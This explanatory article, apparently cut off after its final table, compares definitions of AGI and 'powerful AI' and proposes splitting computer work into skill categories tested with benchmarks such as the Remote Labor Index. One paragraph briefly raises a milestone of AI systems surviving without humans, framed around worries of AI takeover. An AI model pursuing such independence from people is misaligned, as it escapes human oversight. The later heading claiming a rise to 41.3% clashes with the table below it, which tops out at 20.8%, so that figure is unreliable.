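# Splitting "AI can do any computer task" into separate skills: programming, negotiation, robot control, video calls and content creation

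## What does it mean for AI to match people at every computer task?

A computer task is any work that a person can do through a computer with an internet connection. Examples include writing software, negotiating a contract by email, taking a customer's video call and steering a warehouse robot remotely. Many forecasts about advanced AI rest on the broad claim that AI will, by some date, do all of this work at least as well as people. Forecasters care about the date partly because AI research is largely computer work, so a system that could do every computer task could also build its own successors.

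This milestone goes by several names, including "powerful AI", the "drop-in remote worker" and artificial general intelligence (AGI). The definitions differ, so a system could meet one years before another. People who argue about whether the milestone is near or already past often have different definitions in mind.

### Versions of the claim

The most detailed version comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whose *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from a 2024 essay. Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It has every interface available to a person working virtually: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and internet access. It can use these to act on the internet, take directions from people or give them, order materials, direct experiments, and watch or make videos, all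 with more skill than the most capable humans. It works on its own on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei's definition also includes robot control. His system has no body, but it "can control existing physical tools, robots, or laboratory equipment through a computer", and in theory it could design robots for its own use. It is less clear how well the system must control robots, because Amodei sets the standard of skill in the passage on interfaces, which covers "remote operations" but does not mention robots.

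Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gave a shorter version in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025. Cotra described an AI that does remote computer tasks better than the best human experts in every field, including virology and software engineering. The often-repeated phrase "better than the best humans at any remote computer task" comes from Wiblin's summary of the interview.

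Cotra credited the idea to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who calls it "top-human-expert-dominating AI". Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* defines it as AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks that people can do remotely, works at least twice as fast, and costs no more than five times as much. The experts may use only AI tools that existed by January 2023. Otherwise, an expert could hand the task to the AI being tested, and the test would compare the AI with itself.

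Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* popularised the idea of a "drop-in remote worker". *Situational Awareness Summarized* describes a company briefing the AI on its organisation and its specialty, then employing it much like remote staff, with little trouble. Weaker systems may need a lot of preparation before they are useful to a firm, so Aschenbrenner thought the change could come as a sudden jump.

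OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is weaker than Amodei's version because it requires only "most" work, but stronger because it isn't limited to computers. Read literally, it includes nursing, farming and construction. The principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

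*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 piece by Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School in the newsletter One Useful Thing, sets a much lower bar. It defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and explicitly excludes dealing with the physical world and with other people. That leaves out negotiation, phone calls and robots. Even by this definition, Mollick's verdict on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

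### What the versions leave open

| Version | Every task or most? | Better than whom? | Insider knowledge? | Speed and cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Every | The best in the world | Open | 10–100 times human speed; cost open |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (Greenblatt) | Virtually every | Top experts | Open at first, later set aside | At least 2 times as fast; at most 5 times the cost |
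| Drop-in remote worker (Aschenbrenner) | Open | Remote staff | Yes, after a briefing | Open |
| AGI (OpenAI) | Most, physical work included | "Humans" | Open | Open |
| AGI (Mollick) | Most, without people or machines | Most experts | Open | Open |

None of the five skills is defined with a success rate. An AI that finishes a task correctly half the time is much less useful than one that does so 99 times in 100, but either could pass for "better than an expert" if the expert also fails sometimes.

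How the definition treats insider knowledge could greatly change when AI reaches the milestone. A commenter on Greenblatt's post gave the example of engineers in the AI chip supply chain who know their own operation in detail. An AI might be unable to do such a job on the first day but able to take it over after a month of learning with the engineers' help. On a strict reading, that AI doesn't meet the definition, and it could continue to fall short long after it had surpassed people at all the most important work. Greenblatt agreed that the definition had left this unclear, and now uses the term to mean an AI that an employer would prefer to any human expert, setting aside narrow, job-specific experience.

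If an AI can qualify while costing five times as much as a person, people remain cheaper for some work and human labour is not obsolete. The standard is still high, because it applies to every task and AI ability is uneven. A comment on the same post pointed out that a system only five times as expensive as a person at its worst task would have to be far superhuman at most others.

### Making "powerful AI" testable

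Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. To find out what would prove this right or wrong, Greenblatt filled in the blanks in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which came out in late 2025. On Greenblatt's reading, powerful AI could do the following:

1. Automate AI research and development fully or almost fully, so that progress without human help is at least as fast as it would be with human labour.
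2. Automate, fully or almost fully, the remote part of scientific research and development at any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields, once it has enough context.
3. Automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs, or tasks within them, that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt does not require AI to do all of this at once, since there may not be enough computing power. He guesses there would be enough for a substantial fraction of remote white-collar work in America, perhaps more than 25%. The prediction is clearly wrong if AI obviously can't do any of the three by the start of July 2027. Whether AI can automate AI research should be the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. The rest would be messier and take longer to judge, and the public might have to wait even longer if a company kept its strongest system private.

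Some of the vagueness could not be resolved. Anthropic's statements ranged from "we expect" to "could", so Greenblatt had to assume they meant a probability of about 50%. Greenblatt's own estimate was about 6%. It was also unclear whether Amodei had described the minimum for powerful AI or a typical, more capable example.

The intermediate milestones in the same piece are more precise than the final one. Greenblatt started from powerful AI in March 2027 and worked backwards to what should happen before then. In this sketch, by September 2026 AI would succeed more often than not at engineering tasks inside an AI company that would take decent engineers many months, and at 90% of tasks that would take them a few weeks. The tasks are a random sample, and the comparison is with a low-context engineer, someone who has the right skills but no special knowledge of the work, like a contractor on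 the first day. Two people who disagree could at least run the same test, because the kind of task, its length, the success rate and the human comparison are all specified.

Greenblatt quotes Amodei's definition without the clause about robots, and none of the three criteria mentions machines. The standard also changes from a comparison with the best humans in the world to whether AI could take over the work. Negotiating and talking to clients are included only implicitly, as part of "white-collar jobs".

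### The trouble with one yes or no

Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel at the DealBook conference in New York. The moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and seven or eight of about ten panellists thought it more likely than not by 2030. A few questions later, eight of the ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed them on how both could be true, they retreated from the moderator's definition to the much milder one they had in mind when they raised their hands, and said that in a sense AGI was already here.

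In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Even when people use the same definition, they can disagree about whether a model meets it. Late in 2025 the commentator Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, arguing that the model could not do some useful things people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit. Cotra attributed such disagreements to people reading phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in massively different ways.

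Forecasting sites need someone to judge outcomes, and the choice of judge can change the forecast. The Manifold question *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* depends on Leopold Aschenbrenner's own verdict or, failing that, on the best judgement of the person who posed it. One trader said that removing Aschenbrenner as judge would lower the estimate from about 60% to about 50%. Others disagreed about whether an AI software engineer would be enough or the worker had to be general, and about whether a demonstration would count.

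The standard can also rise over time. Once clients try a chatbot before they hire a freelancer, freelancers get only the jobs the chatbot could not do. An AI that could have done most of the remote work on offer in 2022 might therefore look inadequate when judged by the work on offer now.

Cotra proposes replacing AGI with a more vivid milestone, a population of AI systems that could survive and keep growing if every human died, with all the robots, chips and power plants it needs. This milestone is useful to someone who worries about AI taking over the world, but less useful to someone who wants to know whether AI will affect translators or programmers first. Like any single milestone, it also doesn't show how much progress AI has made before reaching it.

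### How researchers measure AI at work

A language model on its own produces text. To do a job, it has to work as an agent, taking a sequence of actions with tools until the task is finished. Software called a scaffold (many writers say "harness") makes this possible. It gives the model tools, memory and instructions, carries out each action the model chooses, and feeds back the result so the model can choose the next one.

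A score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) depends on both the model and its scaffold, and changing the scaffold can change the score substantially. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, for example, puts an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments and leaves it to work out the goal. AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with a standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

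A score also means little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses time as the baseline. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, gives them generally the same instructions as the AI, and records how long they take when they succeed. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, uses the finished product instead. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

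METR's times lead to the measure that forecasters quote most, the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. An agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter, often by a lot. In late 2025, Greenblatt extended METR's trend and projected a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours for the end of 2026.

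A two-hour time horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The name misleads people because the two hours measure the person's time, and the AI is typically several times faster on tasks it completes. The success rate is also an average across tasks, and the AI's chances on individual tasks vary widely. METR's GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

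A larger limitation is that METR's tasks are nearly all self-contained software, machine learning or cybersecurity problems that a computer can grade. Most jobs involve other people and have no automatic grading. METR's human completion times also come from workers with little prior context for the task. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If that is right, a single horizon for "computer tasks" would average some horizons of minutes with others of weeks.

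### What splitting the claim promises

The alternative is to divide computer work into named categories of tasks, then test and forecast each category separately. AI matches people in a category when it meets a stated human standard on a stated share of the tasks, at a stated reliability and cost. Two forecasters whose dates for the broad claim are ten years apart may then find that they agree about programming and differ only about robots. Evidence can also become available for one category while AI is still far from matching people in another.

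Splitting the claim into separate skills also shows what nobody has measured. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) says that forecasters extend trends in what is easy to measure, which is not the same as what they care about. A broad claim can hide this problem because fast progress in programming can be mistaken for progress in every skill. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes addressing it by picking tasks that people really do at work, testing how well AI does them, and repeating the tests regularly.

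Dividing computer work into separate skills does not guarantee good tests of those skills. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks of digital work outside programming, including the Remote Labor Index. They concluded that the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores would not show that AI could do a whole profession.

The five categories cover very different parts of the claim that AI can match people at every computer task. Programming is writing, changing and repairing software. Negotiation is reaching terms, such as a price, salary or contract, with someone whose interests differ. Robot control is operating a physical machine, such as a warehouse arm or laboratory instrument, through a computer. Live voice and video calls require the AI to listen, watch and reply at the pace of conversation. Content creation is making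 text, images, audio and video for an audience or client. Much office work, such as bookkeeping and scheduling, fits none of these categories and needs its own.

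## How can computer work be split into categories?

Researchers have no agreed list of the kinds of work people do at a computer. Some divide the work by activity, some by occupation, some by the mental abilities it requires, and some by how long each task takes. The same result can be classified differently under each scheme. If an AI closes a sale on a half-hour video call, that could be evidence about its ability to negotiate, to do a sales representative's job, to reason and hear, or to complete half-hour tasks.

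### By activity

Computer work can be split into activities such as programming, negotiation, robot control, live calls and content creation. This split is useful for forecasting because each activity has its own technical obstacles. A robot arm has to handle objects that slip, and a voice system has to reply without an awkward pause, but neither problem slows down an AI that writes code. AI can therefore progress at very different speeds in different activities.

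Nobody derived this list from a survey of what people do at work, which is a weakness. Its names also describe different aspects of a task. "Programming" and "content creation" refer to what the worker produces, "negotiation" to the purpose, "video calls" to the channel, and "robot control" to the equipment being controlled. A single task can have a product, a purpose and a channel, so some overlap is unavoidable.

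*OmniaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents from Huawei Cloud and Peking University, uses a different list of ten headings: task understanding, information gathering, planning and decision making, state management (keeping track of what has changed), tool use, code, data analysis, office and document handling, interactive collaboration, and reliability and safety. Only one of the ten is programming, and none covers robots.

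### By occupation

O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. It replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which described the tasks of each job separately. According to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), critics complained that the dictionary lacked a common language for describing different jobs. O*NET still lists tasks specific to each occupation but adds work activities that many occupations share. The August 2026 release has data from workers and occupational experts on 912 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

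O*NET's *Browse by Work Activities* arranges the shared activities in a tree. The four top groups are information input, interacting with others, mental processes and work output. These branch into 9 narrower groups and then 41 activities, such as "getting information" and "selling or influencing others". Workers or experts rate how important each activity is to an occupation and what level of it the occupation requires.

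Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, used the database to find a small set of skills that many computer jobs share. They worked as follows:

1. They took O*NET's 923 occupations and 18,796 tasks.
2. They kept only the tasks that people do on a computer, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations.
3. They labelled the tasks by the broad skill each one needs, which gave the seven skills in the table below.
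4. They dropped communication and decision-making, because they were studying single agents working alone. The other five skills cover 71.9% of the daily tasks in the 287 occupations.
5. They chose 16 realistic tasks to represent the five skills. For each skill, they calculated how much of the employment in occupations using it these tasks represent. The answer ranged from 70.1% to 95.2%, depending on the skill.

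| Skill | Example from O*NET | Closest of the five named categories |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | A human resources manager looks for the causes of personnel problems in statistics | None |
| Engineering | A web developer writes code for a website | Programming |
| Administration and computation | A legal secretary prepares invoices | None |
| Writing | A financial manager prepares a risk report | Content creation, in part |
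| Design | An architect prepares scale drawings | Content creation, in part |
| Communication | An advertising manager arranges publicity with the media | Negotiation or live calls, in part |
| Decision-making | A research scientist approves and adjusts a budget | None |

The percentages in the last step measure how well 16 tasks represent the jobs that use a skill. They are not shares of the whole workforce.

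The amount of "computer work" in the database also depends on how researchers define it. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same people, counted 743 occupations and 5,806 tasks that involve computer use, more than twice as many as in the 2025 study.

Occupations make poor categories, partly because AI lets people do tasks from one another's jobs. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* examined ChatGPT users' work messages and found that 16.8% concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. Among messages about tasks specific to some occupation, the share was 43.5%.

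### By mental ability

Some AI researchers have borrowed the categories that psychologists developed over a century to divide up human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed largely by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

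The list has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a score of 100 means AGI. Each domain's points are split among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) 2, and planning and adaptation 1 each.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
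| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
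| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now old, so their scores are mainly useful for showing how the method works. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories, and its total of 57 doesn't show that difference.

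This scheme does not cover robot control. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with an earlier list of 16 broad human abilities and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones. Negotiation has no domain of its own, and the abilities it needs are spread across domains, with theory of mind under reasoning and reading facial expressions under visual processing.

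*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, has a similar framework. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. "Generation" covers physical movement as well as speech, text and computer control, so robot control is included again, but within a very broad category.

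To use the framework, researchers would give an AI private test questions for each faculty. They would then give the same questions to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and show where the AI falls in the human range on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google announced a hackathon to build the missing tests when it released the framework.

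Ability scores can help explain why an AI fails at a job, but they are hard to convert into a forecast about work because an AI can sometimes do the work without the ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot learn a company's code over time, so its users load all the code into its working memory for each task. The model can still write code this way, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the workaround is expensive and breaks down when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. They also say their score does not directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues say that ability tests are no substitute for testing an AI on the real job.

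### By task length

The researcher Richard Ngo proposed in 2023 to rank AI systems by how much time human experts would need to compete with them. A "t-AGI" is a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. Ngo's examples run from seconds to a year:

- **One second:** recognising an object in a picture, or judging whether a sentence is grammatical.
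- **One minute:** answering questions about a short passage, or blurring part of an image in Photoshop.
- **One hour:** sitting an exam, writing a short article, or giving a legal opinion.
- **One day:** negotiating a business deal, developing a new app, or reviewing a scientific paper.
- **One month:** supervising a large project, or writing a new operating system.
- **One year:** basically everything, since people can nearly always break longer projects into parts.

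Ngo extended the idea to groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats any n people working together for time t, so a system that could outperform all of humanity working for a year would be a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. In 2023, Ngo judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

METR's time horizon is similar to the t-AGI measure, but it is based mostly on software tasks, while a t-AGI has to beat human experts at most cognitive tasks of every kind. If ability varies a lot between kinds of work, as METR expects, an AI could handle month-long programming tasks but only minute-long negotiations. It would count as a t-AGI only for the short task lengths at which it beat experts on most tasks, so its t-AGI rating would not show how good it was at programming.

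Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that completion time depends on who does the task as well as on what the task demands. They prefer to count the distinct steps in the work.

Measuring task length within each category is more useful than replacing the categories with it. For example, "AI can negotiate by email for an hour, but cannot manage a supplier relationship for a year" is clearer than either half alone.

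### Four tests of a good split

A set of categories is useful for forecasting a broad claim if it passes four tests:

1. **Coverage.** Every computer task belongs somewhere.
2. **No overlap.** Each task belongs in only one place, or there is a rule for tasks that belong in several.
3. **Testability.** People can agree on what would show that AI has matched humans in each category.
4. **Weights.** Each category has a stated share of the whole.

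Coverage matters most when someone has a reason to claim success. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, credits the psychometric approach for fixing its ten domains in advance. A developer then cannot drop a domain after seeing that its system failed it. O*NET also has good coverage, at least of work that already exists.

Any realistic split will have some overlap. When Wang and colleagues mapped tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to O*NET's activities, only 27.0% of the tasks needed a single activity, and 32.6% needed four or more. Mental abilities overlap too. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory. Splitting tasks by length produces less overlap, because a task has only one length for a given worker.

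Categories of capability can be hard to test, as a trial by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, showed. In September 2022, it asked experts to rate AI on 13 tasks from occupational exams, using 18 categories from the consulting firm McKinsey. *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* reports that the experts found the categories unclear and inconsistently structured, and were unsure what "human level" meant on the rating scales. In an earlier round, the tasks themselves had caused problems. One was to make a 3D computer model, but the instructions didn't specify the object, so the experts had to guess what they were rating.

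The weakest part of the ability-based approach is its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues gave every domain 10% to reward breadth, and acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that an AI with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would still earn 9 points from speed, even though it could retain nothing between sessions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the related criticism that adding up the scores assumes strength in one domain can make up for the absence of another.

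O*NET makes it possible to base weights on the labour market. Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper estimates the weight of an activity s as

E(s) = Σ n(o) × i(o, s)

where the sum runs over all occupations o, n(o) is the number of people in the occupation, and i(o, s) is the importance of the activity in that job. Multiplying each term by the occupation's median salary gives a weight by pay. Neither figure is the number of people who do the activity on a given day, only a guide to its relative importance.

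### Where the five categories overlap

Some tasks fit more than one category. A sales call by video is both negotiation and a live call, a marketing website is both programming and content creation, and a script that moves a laboratory robot is both programming and robot control. O*NET would avoid some of this overlap because it doesn't separate communication by channel. Its activity "communicating with people outside the organization" covers letters, phone calls, emails and meetings in person. But live calls are worth keeping as a category, because speaking and listening in real time is a separate technical problem, and an AI that negotiates well by email might fail at it.

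The simplest solution is to let a task belong to several categories and count it as matched only when AI can do the whole task. For example, a sales call requires both bargaining and following a conversation, so an AI that can only bargain would get no partial credit for it.

Categories can also overlap because of how AI does the work. In the 2025 comparison, Wang and colleagues recorded 48 human professionals and four agent systems doing the same tasks. The agents wrote programs for essentially everything, including design tasks that people did visually. For such an agent, better programming could also mean better design and data analysis. Forecasters therefore should not treat progress in the categories as independent, even when the human activities look different.

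The five categories have no weights, and current employment would be a questionable basis for weighting robot control. Few people earn their living by steering robots over the internet, so the category would get a tiny weight. But if AI could control robots cheaply, employers might use it for physical work that people now do in person. A weight based on today's jobs would reflect robot control's share of today's computer work, but it could badly understate the economic effect of automating it.

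### Why there has to be a sixth category

The largest problem with the five categories is their coverage. They leave out data analysis, administration and decision-making, which are three of the seven skills that Wang and colleagues found in computer jobs. The National Academies' outline of O*NET's activities lists other work they leave out, including checking information against standards, scheduling, and organising and prioritising work.

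These omissions are large. US employers pay a total of $563.6 billion a year to people in "computer and mathematical" jobs, $869.8 billion to office and administrative support staff, and $1,326.3 billion to managers, according to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Much of this pay, though not all, is for computer work. Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management work as digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples they studied concern management.

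A sixth category, the remaining office work, fills the gap. It has four main parts:

- operating ordinary software, such as booking systems, web forms and spreadsheets;
- analysing data to answer a question;
- administration, such as invoices, records and scheduling;
- managing projects over weeks or months, including deciding what to do next.

It also has to take in professional work that fits nowhere else, such as checking a contract for legal risks.

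A category for leftovers passes the coverage test by definition, so passing is weak evidence that the category is useful. The work in it is very mixed. Matching an invoice to an order takes minutes and has a right answer, but it may take a year to find out whether someone managed a project well. A single score for the category would mean little, so tests need to report its parts separately. The parts overlap too much in practice to be full categories. A project manager analyses data, updates records and uses ordinary software during the same task.

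### One week of work, weighted three ways

The table below shows a plausible 40-hour week for a product manager who works entirely from home. A product manager decides what a software product should do and coordinates the people who build it. The hours and rates are invented for illustration.

A salaried manager earns the same for every hour, so weighting tasks by salary would give the same result as weighting them by hours. Each rate here is instead what a company might pay a specialist to do only that task.

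| Task | Category | Hours | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a rough working version of a feature | Programming | 2 | $90 |
| Agree terms with a supplier by video | Negotiation and live calls | 2 | $180 |
| Bargain over a release date by message | Negotiation | 1 | $180 |
| Run team meetings by video | Live calls | 8 | $60 |
| Interview customers by video | Live calls | 3 | $60 |
| Write a launch announcement and make a demo video | Content creation | 4 | $60 |
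| Analyse how customers use the product | Remaining office work | 5 | $80 |
| Write and revise the product specification | Remaining office work | 5 | $80 |
| Update the task tracker, calendar and expenses | Remaining office work | 6 | $30 |
| Plan the next quarter and chase late work | Remaining office work | 4 | $100 |

The specification is under office work because its readers are colleagues who need it to do their jobs, and the hard part is deciding what the product should do. It could be put under content creation instead, since it is a piece of writing.

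To calculate the weight of a category, add up the value of its tasks and divide by the value of all ten. The value of a task can be 1, its hours, or its hours multiplied by the rate. Splitting the supplier call equally between its two categories gives these weights:

| Category | By number of tasks | By hours | By pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| Negotiation | 15% | 5% | 12% |
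| Robot control | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Live calls | 25% | 30% | 28% |
| Content creation | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Remaining office work | 40% | 50% | 46% |

Remaining office work is the largest category by every measure, although it is not one of the original five. Negotiation's share varies the most between measures. It takes up 5% of the hours but 12% of the pay, because the manager spends little time on it and a skilled negotiator is expensive. Counting the whole supplier call as negotiation would raise its share of pay to 18%.

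The equal split also slightly overstates how much of the job an AI could do if it could handle everything except live calls. The weights give a figure of 70% of the hours, but the AI could not do any of the supplier call, so the tasks it could finish add up to 27 of the 40 hours, or 67.5%. The gap would be wider in a job with more mixed tasks.

The right weights depend on the question. Hours show how much of the manager's time AI could free up, while pay is a better guide to what the work is worth to an employer. Counting tasks is the easiest method but the least reliable, because the result depends on how the list divides the work. If the tracker, the calendar and the expenses were listed as three tasks instead of one, remaining office work would rise from 40% to 50% of the tasks without any change in the job.

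## How can one tell that a category has been matched?

The claim "AI has matched people at graphic design" is too vague to check. Two people could look at the same 50 AI-made logos and disagree, because one compares them with the work of a top agency and the other with what a café owner could draw. To turn a category into a test, someone has to settle six things before the AI starts:

1. which tasks the AI gets, and how the tester picks them;
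2. which people it has to match;
3. what counts as a pass;
4. who judges the work;
5. how many attempts the AI gets, and whether they all count;
6. what it may spend, in money, time and tools.

The choice of pass mark can change whether a category counts as matched, because an AI can earn points for most parts of a task and still produce something that a manager would send back. The research group Epoch AI tested AI on work that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a list of marking criteria. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two newer ones in the title, met the standard that Epoch expects of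 an employee.

### Reliability and repeated attempts

Many jobs need several successes in a row, so an AI that succeeds 80% of the time may not be dependable enough for them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. For five attempts at 80%, that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

| Success per attempt | Five successes in a row | At least one success in five |
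|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The last column shows how much a tester can overstate an AI's ability by counting only its best attempt. An AI that fails half its attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. Repeated attempts are useful if someone can easily pick out a good one, as a computer can when code comes with tests, but not in a negotiation, where the supplier has already read the first offer.

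Attempts are often not independent. Suppose an AI always succeeds at 80% of the tasks in a category and always fails at the rest. Its chance of passing five different tasks drawn at random is still 33%, but its chance of passing one randomly drawn task five times in a row is 80%. An employer would much prefer this AI to one that fails at random, because the employer can learn which tasks not to give it. Testers can tell the two apart only if the AI attempts each task several times.

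### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is the most complete example of a test that settles all six questions for a wide range of computer work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it, as Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues describe in *Remote Labor Index* (2025).

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects. The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and dropped those that did not suit a standard test. They then hired 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. This produced 550 projects. After removing unsuitable ones and adding some from outside Upwork, they had 240 projects in 23 categories. One project called for five short 3D animations of a new pair of earbuds, and another for a browser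 game in which players merge falling objects.

Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the work, and the finished product a professional delivered. According to the freelancers, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633, and the whole set is worth about $144,000. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so AI companies cannot train on them.

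The index's human baseline is the professional's finished work. Mazeika and colleagues kept a project only if a reasonable client would have accepted that work, so the human score is 100% by design. The index therefore cannot measure how often freelancers miss deadlines or disappoint clients, and an AI could score well below 100% and still be as reliable as the average freelancer.

Three trained evaluators separately judge the AI's work on each project, and the majority decides. Each evaluator gives one of three marks: the work is worse than the professional's or unacceptable to a reasonable client, it is as good, or it is better. Either of the last two marks is a pass. In the first round, evaluators took 11 minutes on average. Mazeika and colleagues had initially tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, especially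 in design.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost all the AI work failed in that round, and two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Two further checks provide better evidence. The researchers re-examined every AI success, and two of them judged 50 random cases again and found no good work that the evaluators had failed.

### What the index leaves out

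The index excludes work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring and customer service, and work that requires a team, such as project management. The researchers also instructed the AI agents not to ask questions. A high score therefore doesn't show that AI can negotiate or handle a live call. The index also excludes physical labour and has no projects on robot control.

Some exclusions make the test harder for AI. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and including them would have taught the researchers little. AI's success rate on all freelance computer work could therefore be higher or lower than its score on the index.

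The result also depends on whether projects are counted equally or weighted by price. At launch, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects but earned only 1.2% of the money available ($1,720 of $143,991), because the projects it passed were cheaper than average.

### From 2.5% to 41.3% in a year

The top automation rate has risen quickly. The table uses the launch results, the Center for AI Safety's update of July 2026, and the leaderboard of 10 November 2026 as reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The last column gives each percentage as a number of projects.

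| Results from | Model | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Gemini Argon 4 | 17.1% | 41 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
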